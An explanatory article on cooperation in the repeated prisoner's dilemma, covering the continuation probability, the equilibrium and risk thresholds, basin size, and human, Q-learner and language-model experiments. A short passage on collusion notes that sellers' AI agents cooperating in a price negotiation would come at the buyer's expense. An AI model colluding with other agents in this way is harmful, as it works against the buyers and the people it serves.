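# The shadow of the future in training and whether AI agents sustain cooperation

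## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the agents that play it

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use it as the simplest model of a conflict between private and joint interest. When the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperating can become the better choice, because a player who defects today may lose the partner's cooperation tomorrow. The "shadow of the future" is game theorists' term for how much those expected later rounds matter to a player's current choice. Researchers have measured its effect on people in laboratory experiments since the 1970s. More recently, they have tested AI agents on the same game. Some of these agents learn it by trial and error, while others are given its rules in a prompt.

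The game dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of the prisoners, in which a prosecutor offers each of two suspects leniency for testifying against the other, to explain the game to psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also records John Nash's comments on a draft of Flood's report. Nash distinguished games with a known last round from games that might always go on. Much of what follows relies on his observation that a fixed chance of ending has the same effect as a fixed rate of interest on payoffs.

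### A single round

Four payoffs define the game. Those below come from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), an experiment in which people played for money against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 or against each other. Each cell gives the row player's points.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 30 (reward, R) | 0 (sucker's payoff, S) |
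| **Player defects** | 37 (temptation, T) | 17 (punishment, P) |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 37 points and cooperating earns 30. If the partner defects, defecting earns 17 and cooperating earns nothing. A player who cares only about these points will therefore defect whatever the partner does. The partner reasons the same way, so both earn 17 when they could have earned 30 each by cooperating.

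Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S produce this result. Most authors also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. Here, taking turns would earn each player an average of 18.5 points a round, compared with 30 for steady cooperation.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 30 to 37 by defecting. A promise to cooperate does not remove this incentive unless something outside the game enforces it.

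### Repetition and the random ending

Repetition lets a player base its next move on its partner's last one, and so reward cooperation and punish defection. In theory, though, players who both know which round is the last will defect throughout. If it is round ten, their moves in that round cannot affect later play, so both defect. Round nine then cannot influence round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, needs only a commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds. People seldom carry the reasoning that far. Until the last few rounds of a long game of known length, they behave much as they do in games without a fixed end.

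Backward induction starts from the last round, so it doesn't apply to an endless game. Nobody can run an endless game in a laboratory, so experiments usually use a substitute that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1978. After every round, a random draw decides whether the same pair plays another, and the players know the odds. The probability of another round is called the continuation probability, written here as δ, and the whole run of rounds between the same two partners is called a supergame. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had a participant make this draw by rolling a four-sided die in front of the room.

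The expected number of rounds is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each round. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the sum is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A continuation probability of 1/2 therefore gives two rounds on average, and 3/4 gives four. The chance of continuing is the same after every round, so the expected number of remaining rounds stays constant. At δ = 3/4, a pair can expect three more rounds after finishing its tenth, just as it could after its first.

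The random ending imitates an endless game in which players discount later payoffs. When the players first choose, a point in the third round is worth δ² of a point, because δ² is the chance of reaching that round. A player in an endless game who valued each round's points at δ times those of the round before would apply the same weights, and so would rank strategies in the same order. This equivalence assumes that players care about their expected total points and are indifferent to risk.

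The payoffs and δ determine how strongly the shadow of the future discourages defection. Anwar and Georgalos set δ at 0.8, for an expected length of five rounds. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until the first defection and never afterwards. If the player defects in the first round, they gain 7 points immediately (37 instead of 30) but lose 13 points in every later round (17 instead of 30). With four later rounds expected, the loss averages about 52 points.

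When Dal Bó asked participants how long they expected supergames to last, their average guesses of 1.96 and 3.81 rounds were close to the correct answers of 2 and 4. Reinhard Selten and colleagues raise the harder objection that no experiment can go on forever and that participants know this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, partly agree. They accept that a participant's private estimate of δ may differ from the announced value, and they advise trusting comparisons between high and low continuation probabilities more than results that depend on the exact value. That advice seems sound for machines too, whose private estimates are even harder to measure.

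The prospect of another round evidently affects cooperation independently of the number of rounds. Dal Bó tested this by running some sessions with exactly four rounds and others with δ = 3/4, which gives four rounds on average. In the fourth round, 35 percent of choices were cooperative when a die roll could still lead to a fifth, compared with only 11 percent when everyone knew the fourth was the last.

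### Five strategies

A strategy in a repeated game specifies a move for every possible history. There are infinitely many strategies, but this literature relies mostly on five simple ones. Always defect and always cooperate ignore the partner's moves. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized around 1980. Win-stay-lose-shift also opens with cooperation, then repeats its last move if it earned one of the two high payoffs (T or R) and switches if it earned one of the two low ones (P or S).

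All five can be written as responses to the previous round alone. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect. Each column heading gives the player's own last move, then the partner's.

| Strategy | First move | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
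| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

The four strategies that open with C are indistinguishable until a player defects. If two players cooperate for fifty rounds, you can't tell from their moves whether both are using grim trigger or both are cooperating unconditionally.

Suppose one of two cooperating partners defects once by mistake. Under grim trigger, cooperation ends for good. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each punishing the other's last defection, and earn 18.5 points a round until another mistake breaks the pattern. Two win-stay-lose-shift players recover in two rounds. The victim got the sucker's payoff and switches to defection, while the offender got the temptation payoff and keeps defecting. Both then receive the punishment payoff and switch, and cooperation resumes.

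*A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) names this ability to correct mistakes as one of the strategy's two advantages in evolutionary simulations. The other is that it exploits unconditional cooperators. After an accidental defection against one, it keeps defecting, which stops unconditional cooperators from taking over the population and letting defectors spread. The strategy does poorly against a partner who always defects, because it returns to cooperation every second round and earns an average of 8.5 points a round, where constant defection would earn 17.

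### Too many equilibria

The definition of equilibrium also applies to strategies for the repeated game. Two players who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium if the shadow of the future is long enough, since neither can gain by defecting first. They are also in equilibrium if both always defect, however long the shadow of the future is, because cooperating with someone who never reciprocates only loses points.

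These are two cases of a general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. It says that if players are patient enough and can see each other's moves, almost any division of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) calls the theorem a classical formalization of the idea that the shadow of the future can sustain cooperation. But the theorem also allows equilibria in which players defect, or cooperate in only one round out of three. The economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches", and it makes outcomes hard to forecast.

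Economists have often avoided this problem by assuming that players will settle on the equilibrium that is best for them. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers and found that people do not reliably do so. A forecast therefore needs two thresholds, one for whether cooperation can be an equilibrium and a stricter one for whether it is still the better choice when the partner might not reciprocate.

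### Learners in place of reasoners

Unlike the players described so far, a reinforcement learner isn't told that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and it doesn't know the payoffs or reason about them. It has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy toward actions that were followed by more reward. The learner must take some actions at random, which is called exploration, to find out what rewards the other actions bring.

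The most studied learner in this game is the Q-learner, which stores an estimate of long-run reward for every action in every situation and mostly picks the action with the higher estimate. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026), the situation is the pair of moves from the previous round. Four situations and two actions give eight stored estimates, which are enough to express any of the five strategies above once play is under way. Learning is hard because the partner is learning too. With perfect information, a learner could move straight toward the best response to its partner's current policy, but a Q-learner has only noisy samples of a policy that changes while it collects them. Equilibrium analysis can suggest where two Q-learners might settle, but it takes experiments to find out whether they do. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin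 and colleagues (2026) found that their Q-learners tended to cooperate less than people did, particularly where cooperation was risky.

A language-model agent receives the rules and the history of play as text and replies with a move. The prisoner's dilemma may have appeared many times in its training text. The agent's time horizon can come from either of two sources.

The prompt can tell a model how likely the game is to continue. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) told models that the probability of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, the same values Dal Bó had used with people. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which the chance of ending after each round ranged from 10 to 75 percent. A prompt can also leave out the game's length. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game ran for exactly 15 rounds,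 but the models saw only the number of the current round, and they kept cooperating at rates of about 0.9 to the end. It is hard to say what that shows about the shadow of the future, because when the length is fixed but secret, the experimenter has no control over what the players believe about the next round. Dal Bó had raised the same problem about older experiments with people.

The second place a horizon can be set is in training. When reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, a rule determines how much of the reward from later rounds counts toward an earlier move. Part of that rule is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each round of delay. If training credits each move only with the points from its own round, it rewards defection as a one-shot game would, and a prompt stating a 90 percent chance of another round does not change the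 reward calculation. Conversely, long supergames in training may leave a habit of cooperation that persists when the prompt announces the final round. A Q-learner has no prompt, so its horizon comes only from training. A language model's trained horizon can differ from the one in its prompt, and an experiment that varies the prompt tests only the effect of the prompted horizon.

### Cooperation and collusion

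The four payoffs also fit two gas stations on opposite sides of a road. Every morning each station sets a high price or a low one. If both prices are high, each station earns 30, and if both are low, each earns 17. A station that undercuts the other takes most of the customers and earns 37, while its rival earns nothing. A station playing grim trigger keeps its price high until the other cuts, then sets a low price every day after that. This kind of collusion is a standard application of repeated-game theory.

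Two farms that draw on one well, where cooperating means taking less water, could have the same payoff table as the gas stations, with the same strategies and equilibria. But the table leaves out the effects on other people. Drivers pay more when the stations cooperate, whereas the farms' cooperation keeps the well from running dry and need not hurt anyone else. A longer shadow of the future makes cooperation easier to sustain in both cases, so the farms' neighbors would welcome it, while a competition authority would want to undo it at the gas stations. Anwar and Georgalos list negotiation, financial advice and customer service among the jobs that chatbots already do, and in a price negotiation, cooperation between two sellers' agents would come at the buyer's expense.

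## Computing whether cooperation can last

In theory, whether two players can sustain cooperation depends on the four payoffs and on δ, which is either the continuation probability or a learner's discount factor. These five numbers determine the two thresholds that a forecast needs. They also determine the basin size, which measures how confident a player must be in the partner before cooperating is worthwhile.

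### Two numbers for any payoff table

A player who maximizes expected points cares only about the differences between payoffs, and only about their relative size. Subtracting P from all four payoffs and then dividing them by R − P therefore leaves the strategic problem unchanged. Mutual defection now pays 0, mutual cooperation pays 1, and two numbers describe the rest of the game:

g = (T − R) / (R − P)  and  l = (P − S) / (R − P)

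| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −l |
| **Player defects** | 1 + g | 0 |

The temptation g is how much a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the loss l is how much a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Both are divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, the payoffs are 37, 30, 17 and 0, so that difference is 30 − 17 = 13 points, g is (37 − 30)/13, or 0.54, and l is (17 − 0)/13, or 1.31.

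Normalization discards the scale of the payoffs. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette tested whether this matters by adding each experiment's original scale and offset to a regression of cooperation on g, l and δ. Neither had a significant effect in the first, seventh or fifteenth supergame. The question is still open. In *Optimization Incentives, Learning, and Strategy Selection in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Andres et al. (2026) registered an experiment that holds the normalized game fixed and varies how much a player loses by choosing poorly. Scale can matter for Q-learners because their starting estimates are also in points. Multiplying every payoff by a hundred leaves g and l unchanged but changes the learning problem, unless the starting estimates are also multiplied by a hundred.

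### The equilibrium threshold

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates earns 1 in every round, or 1/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects in the first round earns 1 + g. After that the partner defects forever, the best reply is to defect as well, and every later round pays 0. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g,  or equivalently  δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

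The right-hand side of the second inequality is the equilibrium threshold. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the comparison is the same in every round as long as both players have cooperated. No other strategy can sustain mutual cooperation at a lower δ, because no punishment is harsher than grim trigger's.

Subtracting 1 from both sides of the first inequality gives δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g, which is easier to remember. The left side is the expected number of rounds after the current one, which is 1 at δ = 0.5, 3 at 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. Each of those rounds is worth 1 if cooperation survives and 0 if it doesn't. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if the expected number of later rounds is at least as large as the temptation g.

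### The risk threshold

That condition does not include the loss l. The derivation assumed that the partner would cooperate in the first round, and a player who is sure of that has no reason to worry about being the only cooperator. But always defecting is also an equilibrium, so players usually can't be sure that their partner will cooperate.

Suppose the partner is using either grim trigger or always defect, and the player must choose between the same two strategies. The player's total payoffs are:

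| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 1/(1 − δ) | −l |
| **Always defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

Grim trigger loses l only once against a defector, because it defects from the second round on. If the two kinds of partner are equally likely, grim trigger earns half of 1/(1 − δ) − l on average and always defect earns half of 1 + g. Grim trigger is the better choice if

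1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + l,  or equivalently  δ ≥ (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

This is the risk threshold. In terms of rounds, the expected number of later rounds must be at least g + l, enough to make up for both the temptation and the possible loss. It is always the higher of the two thresholds.

The 50-50 belief comes from risk dominance, a concept John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten devised for one-shot games with two equilibria. It favors the strategy that does better against a partner who is equally likely to play either. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) instead derives the same threshold from axioms that a rule for choosing among equilibria should satisfy. It also tests the threshold on people, using games chosen so that the two thresholds give different predictions.

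Two of those games had δ = 0.75 and g = 1, so δ was well above the equilibrium threshold of 0.5 in both. In one game l was 1, which puts the risk threshold at 0.67, below δ. In the other l was 8, which puts it at 0.9, above δ. The equilibrium threshold alone would predict the same amount of cooperation in both games. But a player who cooperates in the first round of the second game risks losing eight times the per-round benefit of cooperation if the partner defects, with only three more rounds expected in which to earn it back. People cooperated little when the loss was this large, as the risk threshold predicts.

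### Basin size

A threshold sorts games into two groups but doesn't distinguish between games in the same group. Basin size is a graded measure. Instead of assuming a 50-50 chance that the partner plays grim trigger, it measures how high that chance must be for cooperating to be the better choice.

Call that probability p. Grim trigger then earns p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)l, and always defect earns p(1 + g). Setting the two equal and solving for p gives

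basin size = (1 − δ)l / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − l)).

A player who thinks a conditional cooperator less likely than this should always defect. A large basin is therefore bad for cooperation. Below the equilibrium threshold, even certainty that the partner will reciprocate isn't enough, and the basin size is 1 by definition. (The formula itself gives meaningless values there.)

The basin size should be one half at the risk threshold, because the threshold is based on a belief of one half. Setting the formula equal to 1/2 gives 2(1 − δ)l = 1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − l). Collecting terms gives (1 − δ)(1 + g + l) = 1, and solving for δ gives (g + l)/(1 + g + l) again.

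Odds are simpler for quick calculations. The partner's odds of being a conditional cooperator must be at least l / (expected number of later rounds − g). Both games above have three expected later rounds and a temptation g of 1, so the denominator is 2. With l = 1, the required odds are 1 to 2, a basin size of 0.33. With l = 8, they are 4 to 1, a basin size of 0.8.

### Twelve games worked through

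Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, fixed three payoffs at T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and set the reward R at 32, 40 or 48. They used continuation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75. Kasberger and colleagues added 0.9 and 0.95 and compared Q-learners with people on the resulting grid of twelve games.

When R = 40, mutual cooperation yields 15 points more than mutual defection, so g = 10/15 = 0.67 and l = 13/15 = 0.87. The equilibrium threshold is 0.67/1.67 = 0.40, and the risk threshold is 1.53/2.53 = 0.61. At δ = 0.75, the numerator of the basin formula is 0.25 × 0.87 = 0.217 and the denominator is 1 − 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.80, so the basin size is 0.27. The same steps give the other values in the grid.

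| R | g | l | Equilibrium threshold | Risk threshold | Basin at δ = 0.5 | Basin at δ = 0.75 | Basin at δ = 0.9 | Basin at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Raising R lowers l as well as g, even though the sucker's payoff never changes, because l measures the loss relative to the gain from cooperation. The loss is always 13 points, but the gain rises from 7 points a round when R is 32 to 23 when R is 48.

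Cooperation is an equilibrium but does not meet the risk threshold in two of the twelve games, one with R = 32 and δ = 0.75 and the other with R = 40 and δ = 0.5. In the first game, a player should cooperate only if the partner is at least 81 percent likely to reciprocate. The usual assumption that players cooperate wherever an equilibrium allows it would classify both games as cooperative.

The table also shows where a longer horizon makes the most difference. With R = 32, going from δ = 0.75 to 0.9 cuts the basin from 0.81 to 0.22. With R = 48, going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected number of rounds but changes the basin by only 0.03.

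Some researchers measure the safety of cooperation by how far δ lies above the risk threshold, which can rank games differently from basin size. The game with R = 48 and δ = 0.5 is 0.11 above its threshold, and the game with R = 32 and δ = 0.9 is 0.08 above its own, so the first looks safer on that measure. Basin size ranks the second as safer, because its basin is 0.22 and the first game's is 0.38. Dal Bó and Fréchette prefer basin size because there is no particular reason to measure the margin in units of δ instead of g or l. Basin size also has a direct meaning, as the belief at which the better choice changes.

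### What the calculation assumes

The most obvious simplification is the restriction to two strategies, which is partly harmless. Tit-for-tat could replace grim trigger without changing any number in the table, because it also loses l once to a constant defector and then stops cooperating. Grim trigger is also the least risky cooperative strategy, so if any cooperative strategy does better than always defect in a comparison of this kind, grim trigger does too.

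Suppose instead that the partner plays win-stay-lose-shift, a more forgiving strategy that Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners often adopted. A defection then leads to one round of mutual defection, after which cooperation resumes. Over these two rounds, defecting earns 1 + g and then 0, while cooperating earns 1 in each, so cooperation holds only if δ ≥ g. With R = 40, this raises the required δ from 0.40 to 0.67. With R = 32, g is greater than 1, so no δ is high enough. The equilibrium threshold is thus the lowest δ at which some strategy can support cooperation, and a pair of agents that has learned a milder punishment may need a much higher δ.

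The risk threshold has some support that doesn't depend on the two-strategy comparison. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) showed that when δ is above the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and randomize otherwise. This equilibrium survives small disturbances to the payoffs and imperfect observation of moves.

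The second assumption is that the payoffs in the table are the ones the players care about, and that both know it. A person who dislikes cheating a cooperator has a smaller g than the table shows, so thresholds computed from money are too high for that person. Risk aversion also changes the calculation, although Dal Bó and Fréchette report that their 2011 results hold at typical levels of risk aversion. The designer of a reinforcement learner knows the reward exactly, but the learner has to discover it, so the thresholds describe the learner's incentives rather than what it has learned.

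Players must also see each other's moves without error. Suppose that every round of mutual cooperation has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm that sets off both players' grim triggers. Cooperation then survives to the next round with probability 0.9δ, which replaces δ in both thresholds and in the basin formula. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, 0.9δ is 0.675, and the basin grows from 0.27 to 0.38. In a 2009 experiment, Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette found, as expected, that people cooperated more when the signal of their partner's move was more accurate.

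Even if all three assumptions hold, players may not behave as if they had done the calculation. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer and told them that it followed grim trigger. Participants therefore knew their partner's strategy and only had to compare δ with the equilibrium threshold. Only 1 to 3 percent behaved exactly as the comparison prescribes, and only 3 to 8 percent did so at least 95 percent of the time. The indices may still predict average cooperation across a group, but they predict individual behavior poorly.

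A learning algorithm came closer in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), which trained a reinforcement learner to maximize its earnings against a program that imitated human participants. The payoffs of 120, 90, 40 and 0 give g = 0.6 and l = 0.8, with an equilibrium threshold of 0.375 and a risk threshold of 0.583. The learner's opening moves matched the risk threshold at all three values of δ in the study. It defected at 0.4 and 0.55, and cooperated at 0.85. Three matches out of three is limited confirmation, because any switching point between 0.55 and 0.85 would have produced the same result. The setting also suited the theory, because the learner faced a mix of cooperators and defectors, which is close to the assumption behind the risk threshold. For pairs of Q-learners that learn together, *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's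 Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) found that a different index matches the boundary of cooperation better than basin size does.

### More than two players

Fisheries, shared wells and most markets have more than two participants. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) extends basin size to groups of N players and tests the extension in an experiment. A player who cooperates earns $20 if all the others cooperate and $11 − X otherwise. A player who defects earns $20 + X if all the others cooperate and $11 otherwise. Players learn only whether all the others cooperated.

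Here g and l both equal X divided by the $9 gain from joint cooperation. Call this ratio x. The two-player basin size then simplifies to x(1 − δ)/δ. In a larger group, the same expression gives the required probability that all N − 1 others are conditional cooperators. If the others all make the same choice, group size doesn't matter. If each cooperates independently with probability p, they all cooperate with probability p to the power N − 1, so the basin size becomes the (N − 1)th root of x(1 − δ)/δ. With x = 1 and δ = 0.75, a player needs to be 33 percent confident that a single partner is a conditional cooperator, but 69 percent confident about each of three partners who choose independently.

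Boczoń and colleagues chose N and X to distinguish between the two versions. Their four main treatments included 252 of the study's 584 participants. Each session consisted of 20 supergames at δ = 0.75, with new random groups for each supergame. The cooperation rates below come from the last five supergames.

| Players | X | Basin size, independent choices | Basin size, identical choices | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
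|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 35.7% | 18.5% |

Group size clearly matters, which rules out the version that assumes identical choices. The version that assumes independent choices predicts cooperation in later rounds well. Two players with a $9 temptation and four players with a $1 temptation have the same basin size, and they cooperated at similar rates. Earlier two-player experiments imply about 37 percent cooperation in later rounds at a basin size of 0.33 and 16 percent at 0.69, and three of the four treatments were reasonably close to these predictions. The exception was four players with a $9 temptation, where cooperation almost disappeared. Only one of the 1,145 attempts by these groups to coordinate succeeded, and it lasted a single round.

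First-round choices fit less well, differing by 29 percentage points between the two treatments with a basin of 0.33 and by 32 between the two with a basin of 0.69. People seem willing to try cooperating when it costs only a dollar, whatever the odds. The later rounds are a more useful measure for someone worried about lasting collusion. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) found the same effect of group size in a continuous-time game. Cooperation fell as groups grew, although the design held the equilibrium threshold constant.

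Cooperation could still change after groups had gained experience. In further sessions, Boczoń and colleagues changed the group size after ten supergames, keeping X at $9. First-round cooperation rose immediately from 18.3 to 60.0 percent when groups shrank from four to two. When groups grew from two to four, it declined over several supergames and ended at 16.7 percent.

Another treatment required only two cooperators in a group of four, so a player could free-ride if two others cooperated. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if exactly one of the other three does so. At X = $9 this is never likely enough, so the basin size is 1. Groups succeeded in 25.5 percent of rounds, compared with 36.0 percent for two players who both had to cooperate. The index predicted that difference correctly. It also implied that groups needing two cooperators would do worse than groups needing all four,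 which was wrong because the groups needing all four never succeeded in the supergames compared.

The index no longer predicted cooperation once players could talk. In the least cooperative treatment, four players with X = $9, Boczoń and colleagues let each group exchange free-form messages before play began, starting with the eleventh supergame. Cooperation reached 98.8 percent in the first round and 80.6 percent in later rounds, although the payoffs, δ and the basin size of 0.69 were the same as before. Basin size measures how confident players must be that the others will cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile. It can predict cooperation only while players' actual confidence is left to chance, and a conversation can raise that confidence to near certainty.

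The equilibrium threshold still limited cooperation. In a version with the same chance to talk and δ = 0.5, exactly the threshold for this game, 30.0 percent of choices were cooperative in the first round and 4.4 percent in later rounds. At that δ, a player who is certain that all the others will cooperate still gains nothing by joining them.

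## What people do at each continuation probability

### From one supergame to dozens

In the first experiments with a random ending, cooperation responded only weakly to the continuation probability. In Roth and Murnighan's 1978 study, 19 percent of participants cooperated in the first round at a continuation probability of 0.105, 30 percent at 0.5 and 36 percent at 0.895. In a larger study by the same researchers in 1983, cooperation rose from 18 to 37 percent and then fell to 29 percent at the highest probability. Roth later called the results equivocal.

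Dal Bó criticized these designs because participants were actually playing against the experimenter, who followed tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and because their pay was not proportional to their points. In the 1978 study, only the best player won a prize, which turned the game into a contest. But the most serious limitation was probably that each person played only one supergame at each continuation probability.

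In Dal Bó's experiment, 198 students played up to ten supergames at each of three continuation probabilities (δ), with a new partner in each supergame, and earned money for every point. From the fourth supergame on, they cooperated in 9 percent of choices in one-shot games (δ = 0), 27 percent at δ = 0.5 and 37 percent at δ = 0.75.

The experiment used two payoff tables. The risk threshold is 0.67 in both, because g + l equals 2 in both, but the equilibrium threshold is 0.54 in the first and 0.45 in the second. At δ = 0.5, pairs reached mutual cooperation in 3 percent of rounds in the first game and 19 percent in the second. So the equilibrium threshold seems to matter even when δ is below the risk threshold, although 19 percent is still low.

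In their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette gave people far more practice. Each of 266 students played one of six games for 50 minutes, long enough for 23 to 77 supergames. The six games are those at δ = 0.5 and 0.75 in the grid above.

| R | δ | Basin size | First-round cooperation, first supergame | First-round cooperation, all supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 34% | 10% |
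| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

Newcomers did not cooperate more when the continuation probability δ was 0.75 instead of 0.5, and with R = 40 they cooperated less. Over the whole session, the same increase in δ raised cooperation by 16 percentage points with R = 32, 42 with R = 40 and 46 with R = 48.

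Cooperation rates in the groups of games diverged as people played. In games where cooperation was not an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29 percent at the start of a session to 6 percent after 110 rounds. It fell from 31 to 22 percent in the two games between the thresholds, and rose from 47 to 71 percent in the three games above the risk threshold. Even in those three games, cooperation ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions.

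### The pooled estimate

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers for their survey, with 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Nearly three quarters of the participants came from experiments that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both had co-authored, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

They regressed first-round cooperation on g, l and δ, separately for the first, seventh and fifteenth supergames. They then used the fitted equations to predict first-round cooperation in Roth and Murnighan's game, where g and l are both 0.5.

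| Supergame | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 | Increase from lowest to highest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% | 13 points |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% | 39 points |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% | 61 points |

The 13-point gap in the first supergame is not far from the 17 points that Roth and Murnighan observed. Their weak result was roughly what inexperienced players produce, and a longer session would probably have shown a much larger effect. Experience changes cooperation at low and high continuation probabilities but hardly at all in the middle. The gap widens more because people learn to defect in short games than because they learn to cooperate in long ones.

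The equation for the fifteenth supergame is simple enough to use by hand:

first-round cooperation = Φ(−0.71 − 0.39g − 0.36l + 2.19δ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. Only 1,030 participants played that many supergames, so the coefficients are less certain than those for earlier supergames.

### Why clearing a threshold is not enough

Dal Bó and Fréchette also compared average first-round cooperation on each side of the two thresholds.

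| Position of δ | First supergame | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the equilibrium threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Above the equilibrium threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Below the risk threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Above the risk threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Cooperation is higher in games that meet each threshold than in the games that don't, where it is low, and the gap more than doubles between the first and seventh supergames. But 63 percent is still far from full cooperation, and it is an average over very different games. In the three games with δ = 0.875 that met the risk threshold, first-round cooperation by the seventh supergame was 86, 35 and 30 percent.

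Basin size explains much of the difference. It is 0.05 in the cooperative game, where g and l are both a third, so only someone very pessimistic about the partner should defect. In the other two games it is 0.29 (g and l both 2) and 0.35 (g of 0.5 and l of 3.5). Clearing the risk threshold means only that a player who gives the partner a 50-50 chance of cooperating should cooperate. A player who expects one partner in four to reciprocate should still defect in both of these games, and each defection gives the next partner a reason for pessimism. The share of people who cooperated in these two games was also close to the basin size, so a player who knew the true odds would have been nearly indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

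Above the risk threshold, an increase of 0.1 in basin size goes with about 11 percentage points less cooperation by the fifteenth supergame. Below the threshold, basin size has no reliable effect by then, and cooperation is about as rare as in one-shot games, even where it is an equilibrium.

### What happened in the last supergame

If cooperation depends on beliefs about partners, recent encounters should affect it too. In the pooled data, participants whose previous partner had opened with cooperation were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation in the next supergame, usually with a different partner. The effect was largest in the 2011 game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated it at 34 points. In their other five games, it was between 7 and 15 points.

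The length of the previous supergame also affects cooperation, even though it is random. People were 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their last supergame ran for 15 rounds rather than 5. Most participants can work out the expected length, so a mistake about the odds doesn't easily explain this effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that it comes either from the minority who misjudge the length or from people valuing cooperation more after seeing its benefits last longer.

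A person's first choice predicts later cooperation better than either of these. Someone who cooperated at the start of the first supergame was 29 percentage points more likely to do so in later ones. Yet the survey found no robust link between cooperation and risk aversion, gender or economics training in games where cooperation is an equilibrium. Intelligence may be an exception. In one experiment, Eugenio Proto and colleagues grouped people by IQ test score. The groups behaved alike at first, but at a high δ only the high-scoring groups learned to cooperate.

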